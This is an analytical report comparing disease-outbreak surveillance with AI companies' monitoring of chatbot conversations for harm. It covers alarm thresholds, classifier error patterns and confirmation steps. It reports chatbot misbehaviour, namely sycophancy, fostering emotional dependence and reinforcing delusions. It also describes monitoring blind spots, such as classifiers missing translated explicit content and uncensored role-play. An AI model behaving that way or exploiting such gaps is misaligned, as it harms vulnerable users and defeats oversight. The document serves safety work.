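A system for detecting contaminated drinking water in Cincinnati, Ohio, raised 85 alarms between January 2008 and May 2009, and all of them were false. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination* (Haas, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) describes how the city's water utility and health departments monitored emergency calls. Every hour, software searched the last three weeks of calls about symptoms such as stomach pain, fainting and trouble breathing, using the same scan statistic as New York. It raised about five alarms a month, typically over a handful of calls made close together. The largest involved 34 calls and came during a windstorm.

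If the software had run once a day, the threshold should have produced about one false alarm every 40 days. It ran 24 times a day, so random variation had more chances to trigger an alarm, which probably explains part of the excess.

Local officials thought five alarms a month was too many. They were mainly interested in large events, so in May 2009 they added a rule that an alarm must involve at least 17 calls. The system raised only one more alarm by June 2010, and that was false too. The rule would have cut the 85 alarms from the earlier period to seven. But no contamination occurred in those two and a half years, so no alarm could have been true, and we can't tell from the record whether the system would have caught a real case. With the new rule, it would miss an incident that made only a dozen people call.

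A much stricter system monitors deaths in English hospitals. Researchers at Imperial College London track 122 diagnoses and procedures at about 135 hospital trusts, which makes roughly 16,500 series, more than the syndromic team checks. They use a form of CUSUM and set each threshold so that chance alone would trigger an alarm in only 0.1% of series a year. The expected number of chance alarms is therefore

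135 × 122 × 0.001 ≈ 16.5 a year

or about 49 in three years. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, counted 255 alarms between January 2011 and November 2013 (they call them alerts), so chance may have produced 19% of them. The true share could be higher. The calculation assumes that every hospital has the same underlying death rate, and a hospital whose rate is somewhat above average needs less bad luck to cross the threshold.

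Soon after it began in 2007, the system also helped trigger the investigation that exposed severe failings in emergency care at Stafford Hospital.

The system for monitoring hospital deaths is too strict for emergencies. Deaths have to stay above the expected level for some time before they trigger an alarm, and the hospital typically receives a letter about three months after that. England's syndromic surveillance team can't wait that long to learn of an outbreak, so it accepts 100 alarms a day.

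Chance alarms can also make a useless response look effective. The risk of death fell by 38% immediately after an alarm, before the letter could have arrived, and by 61% after nine months. Some hospitals may have spotted the problem themselves, but a lower count also tends to follow an unusually high one whatever anyone does, which statisticians call regression to the mean. An AI company that adjusts its chatbot after an alarm and sees the count fall the next week should not assume that the adjustment worked.

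### How common serious harm is in chats

The PPV depends so heavily on the base rate that a company needs some idea of how common each harm is. OpenAI published these estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025:

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

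For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than one billion weekly ChatGPT users. If the share of users has stayed the same, about 1.5 million people a week now show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

These rates mostly measure distress rather than harm done by the chatbot, since someone who mentions suicide may receive a helpful reply. OpenAI's later figures for GPT-5.4, which include 32 replies in 100,000 that encouraged emotional dependence, are closer to a rate of harm because they count what the chatbot did.

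OpenAI calls the 2025 figures initial estimates that may change materially, and warns that small differences in measurement can greatly affect them. It doesn't say how often its detection system is wrong. It reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether the users were in distress.

If the message figures are the share of messages that the system flagged, its false-positive rate must be far below the 1% in the example, because a system that flagged 1% of harmless messages would flag far more than 0.05% of all messages. Even a rate that low doesn't show that the flags are right. If no user showed any sign of psychosis, a system that wrongly flagged 0.01% of messages would still produce an estimated rate of 0.01%.

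Anthropic has published more about its method. *Who's in Charge?* also examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

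The most common severe problem was a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot. This risk appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, but they also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting someone they suspected of conspiring against them. In 0.018%, users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own values, and many said they regretted it. The researchers think both figures are probably too low, because people who are harmed may not realise it or return to the chat to say so.

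When the larger model's grades were compared with human ratings of 50 conversations, they matched exactly in 74% of 350 ratings and came within one level in 96%. That is reasonable agreement on a difficult judgement, but it is weak support for a rate of 0.076%. If the model wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would amount to 0.05% of conversations, about two-thirds of the reported figure. To be 95% confident that the error rate was lower than that, someone would have to check about 6,000 harmless conversations and find no mistakes. The screening step, on the other hand, lowers the estimate, because it missed a little over 10% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem.

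Checking the flags directly would be easier. The reported rate corresponds to about 1,140 severe cases, and reading a random 100 of them would give a fair estimate of the PPV. But the researchers viewed no user data without permission, so they couldn't simply read a sample.

### Mistakes that come in groups

The worked example treats false positives as random, but real classifiers often repeat the same mistake, and clustering can reveal the pattern.

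Tamkin and colleagues used this to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. They took a random sample of Claude.ai conversations and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. They then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation across clusters was 0.71, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the two measures shared about half of their variation (0.71 squared).

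The disagreements were more useful than the correlation. In some clusters, the classifiers flagged many conversations that the model considered harmless. They flagged requests for help with résumés, perhaps because a résumé contains personal details that someone might use to track a person. They also flagged programming questions related to security, requests for advice about profile pictures, and the combat statistics of characters in Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy game in which players discuss weapons, attacks and damage at length.

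In other clusters, the model rated the conversations as concerning but the classifiers flagged too few of them. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, although Anthropic's rules prohibit explicit content in any language. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in one about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may have refused some of the requests that the classifiers missed.

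Mistakes like these are easier to fix than random ones. Teaching a classifier to recognise game statistics could remove a whole group of false flags, much as MUSES stops reporting a kind of cluster after staff dismiss it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, clustering exposed a similar error. One classifier was meant to flag users who treated the chatbot as an authority over them, for example by calling it "Master". It also flagged conversations in which users made the chatbot call them "Master".

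But the comparison doesn't show what share of Anthropic's flags were right. Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's ratings as the truth, although the model also makes mistakes. If it and the classifiers misread a kind of conversation the same way, that cluster will show no disagreement. Comparing averages can also miss errors. In a cluster of 1,000 conversations with ten harmful ones, a classifier could miss all ten and flag ten harmless ones, and its flag rate would still be correct.

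### Stricter thresholds and repeated checks

A company with 5,000 clusters could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm. The Bonferroni correction, the best-known correction for multiple tests, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To limit the risk of any false alarm in a given week to 5%, the company would test each cluster at a significance threshold of 0.05 / 5,000, or 0.00001, instead of 0.01.

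This correction would remove nearly all the false alarms, but also many of the true ones. Suppose a harm appears in an average of 40 conversations a week and the count varies only by chance. The alarm threshold is about 55 at the 1% level and about 70 with the correction. If the harm then rose to an average of 60 conversations a week, the count would pass 55 in about 70% of weeks but 70 in only about 10%.

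Another correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms instead of trying to prevent them all. For each cluster, the company calculates a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a count at least that high. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × q

Here p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest p-value and q is the share of false alarms that the company will tolerate. The company raises an alarm for the k clusters with the smallest p-values. With 5,000 clusters and q at 20%, a harm that affects only one cluster needs a p-value of about 0.00004 or less, which is nearly as strict as the Bonferroni correction. If 50 clusters pass, the limit rises to 0.002. So this method is most useful when a faulty update affects many clusters at once, and helps little with a harm in a single cluster.

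Waiting a week is often a better choice. If the company keeps the 1% threshold but requires a cluster to exceed it two weeks in a row, chance will produce an alarm in about 1 test in 10,000, or one false alarm every two weeks instead of 50 a week. This assumes that one week's random variation doesn't carry over into the next, and that the company compares both weeks with the same earlier baseline. A lasting rise would still trigger an alarm, but a week later.

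A second check works for individual conversations too. If another classifier, just as accurate as the first, examined the 10,094 flags in the example, it would keep about 90 true ones and 100 false ones, raising the PPV from under 1% to 47%. This calculation assumes that the two classifiers' errors are unrelated. If both mistake game statistics for violence, the second check will remove few of those flags.

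Companies may also have good reason to loosen their thresholds. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block harmful content, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was. The company adjusted the thresholds so that protections would take effect when they should.

The right threshold depends on what the company does after a flag. Showing a helpline number to 100 people for every one who needs it does little harm, so a PPV of 1% may be acceptable. Suspending 100 accounts to catch one offender would not be acceptable, which is one reason Anthropic takes no automatic action based on clusters alone.

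### Ranking in place of alarms

Staff can read only a limited number of flags, whatever thresholds a company sets. At two minutes each, the 10,094 flags in the first example would take 336 hours to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in ChatGPT messages.

Ranking items lets staff fit their review to the time they have. Software scores every item by how unusual it is, and staff read from the top until they run out of time or stop finding anything important. New York's staff reviewed clusters in much the same way in the second MUSES trial.

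*Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger system at Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group, which collects health data from across the United States. The system processes up to five million data points a day. When the group tried ordinary thresholds, it got tens of thousands of alarms. The software treated urgent and trivial alarms alike, and on a quiet day reviewers couldn't tell whether nothing unusual had happened or the thresholds were badly set. The new system ranks the data instead. Reviewers can filter the list by place or source, compare a county with its neighbours or its state, and see on a map where the most unusual data are.

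Over three months, reviewers using the new system recorded 54 times as many events per minute as they had when searching a dashboard by hand. The paper's summary presents this as an improvement on alarm-based methods, but the group had already given up on alarms before the comparison. The new system was only five times as fast as an earlier prototype that also used ranking, so much of the gain may have come from having a ranked list of any kind. The group had only three reviewers, who used each version in turn, so practice may also have helped.

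The events included data errors as well as possible outbreaks, and recording more of them doesn't necessarily mean catching outbreaks sooner. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers probably missed more events because they never reached them on the list than because they misjudged the ones they saw. Reviewers might also stop too early if a few items near the top are dull.

Ranking doesn't make any single item more likely to be real. If the scores are poor, staff will spend just as much time reading false alarms. Ranking may also place problems that affect small groups too low on the list. Prospective users of the Delphi system worried that a fully automatic method would overlook thinly populated areas, because an outbreak is harder to spot in small counts. For the same reason, a chatbot harm that appeared only in a less common language could stay near the bottom of a company's list.

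Another way to shorten the list is to train a program on past decisions. Lake and colleagues trained several on the English record, and the simplest picked out 864 of the 67,505 alarms as worth an alert or further monitoring. Those 864 included 365 of the 442 alarms that the team had acted on, but left out eight of the 62 that had led to alerts.

Reading 864 alarms instead of 67,505 would save a great deal of work, but the program depended on staff having already scored each alarm and decided whether to call in a senior epidemiologist. It also learned only from past threats. A program trained on old decisions could therefore filter out the harms a company most needs to find, those that nobody has named yet.

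### A single grave case

None of these remedies would help clustering find a harm that happens only once. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their tool is no use for detecting a single example of extreme misuse. Suppose one person persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a dangerous poison. Like the loyalty scores, that conversation would disappear into a larger cluster, perhaps one about chemistry. Showing analysts even the smallest clusters, as Anthropic does in safety investigations, wouldn't help, because the conversation would have no cluster of its own. Replaying old conversations before a release wouldn't help either, since OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000.

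A classifier that examines each conversation separately could catch the poison case. But if the case is one in a million, the classifier in the first example would also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations. A classifier built for one specific danger might wrongly flag only one harmless conversation in 100,000, which would leave staff about ten false flags to read per million conversations. But it would find only a danger the company had already thought of.

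Health departments' counts would probably miss the first few victims of a biological attack, so they also need doctors who recognise a strange case and report it. An AI company's best chance of learning about a single unforeseen harm is probably a report from someone who saw it, such as the user, a relative or the police.

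## From alarm to action

After staff rule out artifacts and obvious false alarms, they have to find out whether anyone is being harmed and decide what to do. Health departments start with checks that take little effort and move on to more demanding ones. AI companies can copy much of this, but they have no laboratory test, and some of their hardest decisions concern a single user.

### How a health department confirms an outbreak

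Suppose a city's software raises an alarm about a rise in vomiting cases. Staff first check the data feed, because a hospital may have sent the same file twice. They then read the patients' records to see whether they have anything in common, such as age or neighbourhood. Next they check a second source that should show the same rise, such as calls to a health line or what doctors on duty have noticed. If the rise still looks real, they collect specimens for a laboratory.

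New York's staff follow much the same steps, according to *Field investigations of emergency department syndromic surveillance signals*. They used these steps to trace the diarrhoea and vomiting of November 2002 to norovirus.

For illnesses whose symptoms vary a lot, such as Legionnaires' disease, Smith and colleagues still regard laboratory confirmation as the mainstay of surveillance. But it can be slow. In Lancashire, the extra infections turned up nearly three weeks after the first alarms. The water company had told people to boil their water without waiting for proof that the water had made anyone ill. That was reasonable, because boiling water is a nuisance but does little harm, and many people could have fallen ill during a delay.

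It helps to make some of these decisions beforehand. In its protocol, *TxS2 Monitoring Data and Responding to Alerts*, the Texas health department tells local departments to agree on when they will start notifying partners about a flag they consider valid, and to prepare templates for messages to other health departments and the public.

### England's two-stage assessment

England's surveillance team can't investigate every alarm in depth, so it scores them. On a typical Monday, as Morbey describes it, staff check the data, the software runs its tests, and a set of rules then ranks the alarms by priority. The ranking depends on, for example, whether an alarm is local or national and whether it concerns a specific illness or a general one. Staff can override the rules.

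An analyst then scores each prioritised alarm on four questions. If the score is high enough, a consultant epidemiologist usually considers four more.

| Who decides | Question | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | How far is the count above the threshold? | 1–3 |
| Analyst | Is the alarm a repeat? | 1–2 |
| Analyst | Does it go against the national trend? | 1–2 |
| Analyst | Do several surveillance systems show it? | 1–3 |
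| Epidemiologist | Is it unusual for the season? | 1–2 |
| Epidemiologist | Do the cases cluster unusually on the map? | 1–2 |
| Epidemiologist | Has the mix of ages changed? | 1–2 |
| Epidemiologist | Are patients more seriously ill? | 1–2 |

Suppose calls about breathing trouble in one city are far above the threshold for the second day running. The rest of the country shows no such rise, but the city's emergency departments and out-of-hours doctors do. The analyst would give the alarm all ten points. The epidemiologist would add seven because the rise is unusual for July, most patients live in a few neighbouring districts, and more of them than usual need a hospital bed, though their ages are normal. The total would be 17 out of 18.

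The epidemiologist considers the total along with whatever else the team knows, then decides whether to issue an alert, keep monitoring or take no action. In the record that Lake and colleagues analysed, alarms that led to an alert averaged 6.81 points from the analyst, compared with 5.04 for those that led to no action, though some low-scoring alarms also led to alerts. Analysts scored nearly all of the 67,505 alarms, but epidemiologists' scores exist for fewer than 600. Analysts also added about 0.1% of the entries by hand, for instance when they noticed a change that the software had not flagged.

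The process can be quick. During the 2012 Olympics, the team had to send out its assessment by 3 p.m. every day. According to the Health Protection Agency, 94% of the 73 bulletins arrived on time and the latest was five minutes late. Two groups of six people alternated every four days, and each left the other a written record of unfinished actions.

### Can software make the decision?

Of the programs that Lake and colleagues trained on the team's past decisions, they recommend the simplest, the one that picked out 864 alarms for attention. It uses a method called naive Bayes:

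P(C | A₁, …, A₂₅) ∝ P(C) × P(A₁ | C) × … × P(A₂₅ | C)

C is a possible decision: alert, monitor or no action. A₁ to A₂₅ are 25 features of the alarm and its assessment, such as the syndrome, the region and the scores. P(C) is how common the decision was in the past, and P(A₁ | C) is how often alarms with that decision had the first feature. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If half of past alerts came from emergency departments but only a tenth of dismissed alarms did, that feature favours an alert by five to one. The program multiplies the figures for all 25 features and chooses the decision with the highest result. The method is called "naive" because it assumes the features are unrelated among alarms with the same decision.

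The program recognised 32 of the 62 alarms that had led to an alert (just under 52%) and classed most of the others as worth monitoring. When the researchers combined "alert" and "monitor" into one category, its success rate rose to 82.6%. It also classed 72 other alarms as alerts, so only 31% of its alerts matched the team's. A more complicated program was right about 11 of the 13 alarms it classed as alerts, but missed the other 51 that had led to one.

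The program was fairly good at picking out alarms that deserved attention, but poor at judging which ones to pass on. Lake and colleagues think the epidemiologists relied on their experience and awareness of wider threats, which the database didn't record. The most informative feature was the analyst's own judgement about whether to call in an epidemiologist.

The researchers therefore recommend that the software advise people rather than replace them. It might show an analyst that an alarm has a 1% chance of being an alert, a 3% chance of needing monitoring and a 96% chance of needing no action. This could be particularly useful for training new staff. A modern language model might do better, because about a third of the entries include a written summary that the researchers' programs could not read. But it would still lack anything the epidemiologists knew but didn't write down.

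### Ontario's trial of a standard response

A trial in Ontario tested whether a standard procedure would help local health agencies respond to alarms. Rivera, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response*, gave nine of 15 agencies alarms from a standard algorithm, a form of CUSUM, in addition to their usual ones. These nine also received a three-step protocol: rule out errors in the data, check whether the cases cluster by person, place or time, and use other information to judge how much the alarm matters. The other six carried on as before.

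From October 2013 to February 2015, staff recorded in logbooks what they did about 1,969 alarms for respiratory and flu-like illness. (The paper calls them alerts.)

| | Agencies with the protocol | Other agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 942 | 1,027 |
| Staff checked for data errors | 24% | 8% |
| Staff checked for clustering | 70% | 85% |
| Staff took some action | 41% | 55% |
| Some action, first year | 18% | 82% |
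| Some action, second year | 58% | 38% |

Overall, agencies with the protocol acted on fewer alarms, but in the second year they acted on more. The researchers couldn't explain the change. After they adjusted for differences between agencies, the protocol's effect was statistically significant only in the first year.

"Some action" was often minor. In about two-thirds of cases it included "watchful waiting", which meant checking the figures again the next day. Staff told hospitals or other outside bodies about only 9% of the alarms.

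No agency reported that an alarm had led it to an outbreak, so the trial can't show which agencies made better decisions. The agencies with the protocol may have acted less often because they were more discriminating, as Rivera and colleagues suggest.

The logbooks also had serious gaps. For 19% of alarms, staff didn't record whether a response was warranted. When they said it was, they recorded no action 16% of the time, and when they said it wasn't, they recorded an action 38% of the time. The researchers used the written notes instead of these answers, although staff may have copied and pasted some of the notes.

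Staff also did not follow the protocol closely. The nine agencies checked for data errors in 38% of alarms in the first year and only 13% in the second. An ice storm in December 2013 may have raised the first-year figure, because it disrupted the data and may have made staff watch for errors. The standard algorithm could do little to help, because its alarms arrived about a week late and made up only 11% of the total.

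The smallest agencies, which served fewer than 150,000 people and had only part-time staff for this work, found it especially hard to respond. Rivera and colleagues contrast Ontario with England, where a central team assesses every alarm and passes on only those that meet its criteria. An AI company could easily centralise the work in the same way. It could also avoid the gaps in Ontario's logbooks by requiring reviewers to record a decision for every alarm, even a decision to do nothing.

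### From a cluster to a banned account

Tamkin and colleagues describe several cases in which Anthropic followed up suspicious clusters. In one, many accounts had asked Claude for keywords on the same topic, to help web pages rank higher in search results. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Authorised staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and coordinated to produce spam, and removed them. In a similar case, many accounts had used the same elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually ban people for a single violation of that kind, but it removed these accounts because they were coordinated.

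Another investigation began with heavy traffic from several accounts. Staff found that the accounts were reselling access to Claude without permission, and removed them.

Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic staff reviewed clusters of political conversations without knowing exactly what they were looking for. Some clusters were harmless, such as one about how the American political system works. When others looked suspicious, staff often ran the tool again and read a limited number of conversations, then removed accounts where they found violations. Most of the activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibit.

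After Claude's computer-use feature launched in October 2024, Anthropic ran the tool on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had operated a computer. Staff used the results to learn what kinds of harm were occurring, improve the company's protections, and act against accounts.

These investigations resemble the early steps in New York. Staff notice an unusual group, read some of its records, and use information about the accounts as a second source. A person then decides what to do. Tamkin and colleagues describe the tool's output as a starting point that needs checking, partly because a cluster can include people who have done nothing wrong. If a shopkeeper had asked for keywords on the same topic as the spammers, an automatic ban on the whole cluster would have removed the shopkeeper too.

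Anthropic's cases were relatively easy to confirm because the violations happened on its own service, so nobody had to find out what had happened to a person elsewhere. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless, so we can't compare Anthropic's record with England's one alert per thousand alarms.

### What could replace the laboratory test

A norovirus test shows that a patient is infected and identifies the virus. A chatbot company has to find out separately whether its chatbot behaved badly and whether that behaviour hurt anyone. The methods below are inferences about how it could find out both, with the invented chatbot that gives people's partners a "loyalty score" as the example.

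The company could try to reproduce the behaviour by putting similar questions to the old and new versions many times, because a chatbot's replies vary. If the new version gave a score in 60 replies out of 100 and the old one never did, the update would almost certainly be the cause. Epidemiologists rarely have evidence this direct, since they can't rerun an outbreak with a different water supply. But if the behaviour occurs in only one reply in 1,000, a test of 100 replies will miss it about 90% of the time, and the company would need about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Behaviour that depends on a long conversation may not reappear unless staff recreate that conversation.

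A second classifier could check whether the original conversations contained loyalty scores, provided its errors were unrelated to the first one's. Neither this check nor reproducing the behaviour could show whether anyone had left a partner because of a score.

To find that out, the company could interview people who received a score. Couples also break up for other reasons, so it should interview a comparison group who asked similar questions and received ordinary advice. Interviews would reveal harm that never appears in the logs, but the people most upset might refuse to take part, and others might blame the chatbot for a decision they had already made.

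Reports from doctors and therapists would provide evidence from outside the company. The US Food and Drug Administration collects such reports about medicines. Manufacturers have to report harms, while doctors and patients can do so voluntarily. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for a similar system for AI. A clinician can tell that a patient is in crisis, but would have to ask about chatbot use to link the crisis to a chatbot. Even then, the clinician might not know whether the chatbot caused the crisis or the patient turned to it afterwards.

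| Evidence | Shows harm to a person? | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the behaviour | No, only text | That the model behaves this way, and which version does |
| Separate classifier | No, only text | That the flagged conversations contain the behaviour |
| User interviews | Yes, as users describe it | What people did next and how it affected them |
| Clinicians' reports | Yes | That a patient came to harm, but often not why |

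The strongest case would combine both kinds of evidence, for example a behaviour that staff can reproduce and interviews with people it has hurt. A company doesn't always have to wait for that. Withdrawing a faulty update, like telling people to boil their water, may annoy them but does little harm if the alarm is false. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, without first proving that it had injured anyone.

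### When the alarm is about one person

A company that sees loyalty scores spreading can correct the chatbot without knowing who received one. If the company is wrong, it has wasted some work. But mistakenly reporting a user to the police could seriously harm that person. Even an accurate cluster is not enough evidence to report someone, since what is true of most people in a group may not be true of a particular member.

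OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of possible violence. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account, and trained reviewers read it in context. They can dismiss the case, send it for more detailed review or ban the user. A small number of cases go to investigators, who assess the risk in depth using structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The process resembles England's two stages, but the statement does not list the criteria or explain how investigators weigh them.

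OpenAI also has less drastic options. If a teenager shows signs of acute distress, it may notify parents who have linked their account to the teenager's. In April 2026 it was also planning to let adults name a trusted contact it could notify if they seemed to need support. Users can appeal a ban.

In one documented case, OpenAI banned a user but did not tell the police. In June 2025 its automated system flagged the account of someone who had described gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. In February 2026 the person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight people. OpenAI contacted the police about the account only after the shooting.

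O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required before referring a case. The company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user who is planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria.

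Several lawsuits instead allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued the company in California for failing to warn the police.

By either account, the software had found the user and people had read the posts, so a better classifier would not have solved the problem. Nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting.

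The letter suggests another weakness. O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to "several months" earlier, which would put it before the shooting. If so, OpenAI apparently did not apply the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. A company that loosens its threshold should review old cases again, at least the most serious ones.

The ban also made it harder to keep watching the user. England's epidemiologists can choose to monitor an alarm that worries them but doesn't yet justify an alert. Once OpenAI had closed the account, it could see what the person wrote only if it recognised them on another account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered the person's second account only after the shooter's name became public.

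But a lower threshold has drawbacks too. O'Leary does not say how many other people OpenAI had banned for similar conversations. If there were 1,000 and only one went on to attack anyone, referring them all would have sent the police after 999 people who attacked no one. Some people might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts and lose a chance to be steered towards help.

### Legal duties to report

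Tumbler Ridge has drawn attention to what Van Dort calls a gap in the reporting of serious online threats. A duty to warn the police about a dangerous user is separate from a duty to tell a regulator that an AI system has caused harm. Existing laws mainly address the duty to tell a regulator, and only partly.

Gailmard and colleagues reviewed the rules on reporting incidents in 2025. The EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, includes a duty to notify the authorities of serious incidents that cause harm or violate fundamental rights. EU data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. In the United States, a 2022 law sets the same limit for reporting serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, though officials had not yet finished the detailed rules. Congress had not passed a general duty to report harm caused by AI. State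 legislatures had taken the lead in regulating AI, so a company's duties may vary by state.

Gailmard and colleagues recommend making reports mandatory at first only for a narrow set of very serious events, and voluntary for lesser ones. If the definition of a serious event were too broad, regulators would receive so many trivial reports that they might miss the important ones, just as health departments can miss important alarms when they receive too many.

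Under the proposed system, companies would report events that have already happened. A company with a suspicious cluster but no confirmed harm might therefore have nothing to report, which could discourage it from investigating. Aviation has reduced a similar problem by protecting people who report safety incidents. Pilots who report to a system run by NASA receive some immunity from penalties, including licence suspension.

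## What privacy protection costs in detection

Someone has to look at the cases behind an alarm to confirm a harm, and privacy protections limit who can do that. The usual protection is aggregation, or releasing facts about groups instead of individuals. Aggregation hides small clusters, either by mixing them with unrelated cases or by dropping any group below a minimum size. Even when a cluster does appear, an analyst who sees only the total can't check the individual cases.

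### Blurring patients' addresses

In *Privacy Protection versus Cluster Detection in Spatial Epidemiology*, Olson, Grannis and Mandl (2007) measured how many clusters are missed when patients' locations are made less precise. They added artificial outbreaks of ten patients, each within a circle of 0.5 to 3 km in radius, to three years of data on respiratory visits to a city children's hospital. They then used a scan statistic to search two versions of the data, one with exact home addresses and one with every patient moved to the centre of their postcode.

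In 17,600 runs of each version, the scan found a significant cluster 73% of the time with exact addresses and 45% of the time with postcodes. If we count only clusters that included at least half of the ten added patients, the figures fall to 68% and 39%. Clusters found with postcodes also included an average of ten unrelated patients, compared with four for exact addresses, so investigators would have had to interview more people unnecessarily. The loss was greatest when an outbreak crossed a postcode boundary, because using postcodes then moved neighbours apart.

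In *The cost of obfuscation when reporting locations of cases in syndromic surveillance systems*, Jeffery, Ozonoff and colleagues (2006) found the same tendency with simulated outbreaks on Cape Cod, Massachusetts. They could detect fewer outbreaks as the areas they used to report locations got larger.

*Influence of Spatial Resolution on Space-Time Disease Cluster Detection* (Jones and Kulldorff, 2012) later found almost no loss in detection across 10,000 simulated outbreaks of lung infection in Tennessee. Replacing addresses with postcodes lowered the chance of detection by about 1.4% on average, and replacing them with counties lowered it by 2%.

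The size of the outbreaks probably explains much of the difference. Those in Tennessee were up to 48 km in radius, while an average postcode there has about the same area as a circle 6 km in radius, so blurring addresses hardly changed the pattern of cases. The scan rarely found the smaller outbreaks even with exact addresses, so blurring could not reduce their detection much. Jones and Kulldorff also counted any significant cluster as a detection, wherever it was. When they checked locations, the blurred data did worse, particularly for small outbreaks.

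The loss in detection also depends on how locations are blurred. In *A context-sensitive approach to anonymizing spatial surveillance data*, Cassa, Grannis and colleagues (2006) moved each patient's location a random distance that depended on local population density. An average move of 0.25 km made patients much harder to identify but lowered the scan's sensitivity by less than 4%.

Together these studies suggest that blurring does little damage to detection as long as it is finer than the pattern being sought. This is a problem for anyone looking for new harms, because they can't know in advance how small the pattern will be.

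### A way back to the patient

*Effect of spatial resolution on cluster detection* compares health officials to doctors. By this comparison, it seems odd to degrade the data before officials see them, because nobody would protect a patient's privacy by hiding relevant facts from the doctor. Health departments still accept some limits on what they see, because patients choose to tell their doctors things, while surveillance collects records of people whom nobody suspects of having a dangerous disease. The departments also keep a way to learn more when they need to.

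First, public health agencies have legal authority. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, lets hospitals share records without patients' permission with a public health authority that may legally collect them. *Exploring access to genomic risk information* quotes the provision, which covers both surveillance and investigations.

They also use records without names. CDC's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2023) describes the rules for BioSense, the platform that holds the national program's data. State agencies and other contributors replace each medical record number with a code before they send the data, so CDC can link records from the same visit without knowing whose they are. It receives the month and year of birth but not the day. Every week, software scans the data for names, addresses and other forbidden details. If a hospital has sent any, CDC deletes those records and blocks the hospital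 until someone fixes the problem.

CDC keeps the free-text medical notes, although they could contain something revealing. CDC calls them "the life blood of syndromic surveillance" in its assessment, because staff can search them for unusual events that no existing category covers. Staff also use them to check whether visits are in the right categories, a check that researchers using Anthropic Insights can't make.

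Finally, officials can go back to the hospital. Lazarus, Yih and Platt (2006), in *Distributed data processing for public health surveillance*, describe an American system in which patients' records never leave the health care provider. The provider runs software on its own computers and sends out only the number of new cases of each syndrome in each postcode each day. If a count looks too high, the investigation goes as follows:

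1. A health official calls a designated clinician at the provider.
2. The clinician can send a list of the cases, with each patient's sex, five-year age group, postcode and diagnosis, but no name or record number.
3. If the list looks worrying, the official picks out cases by date and line number and asks for a review of their medical records.
4. The clinician matches those lines to a fuller list, which stays with the provider, and opens the records.

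Officials therefore learn more about individuals only as the evidence of a problem gets stronger. Most patients never appear in anything but a count.

Keeping the records with the provider also makes the counts more accurate. People often see a doctor several times about one illness, so the software must recognise returning patients to avoid counting each visit as a new case. It excludes repeat visits for the same syndrome within 42 days. An AI company has a similar problem when one distressed user starts 30 conversations, and can solve it only by linking conversations to accounts.

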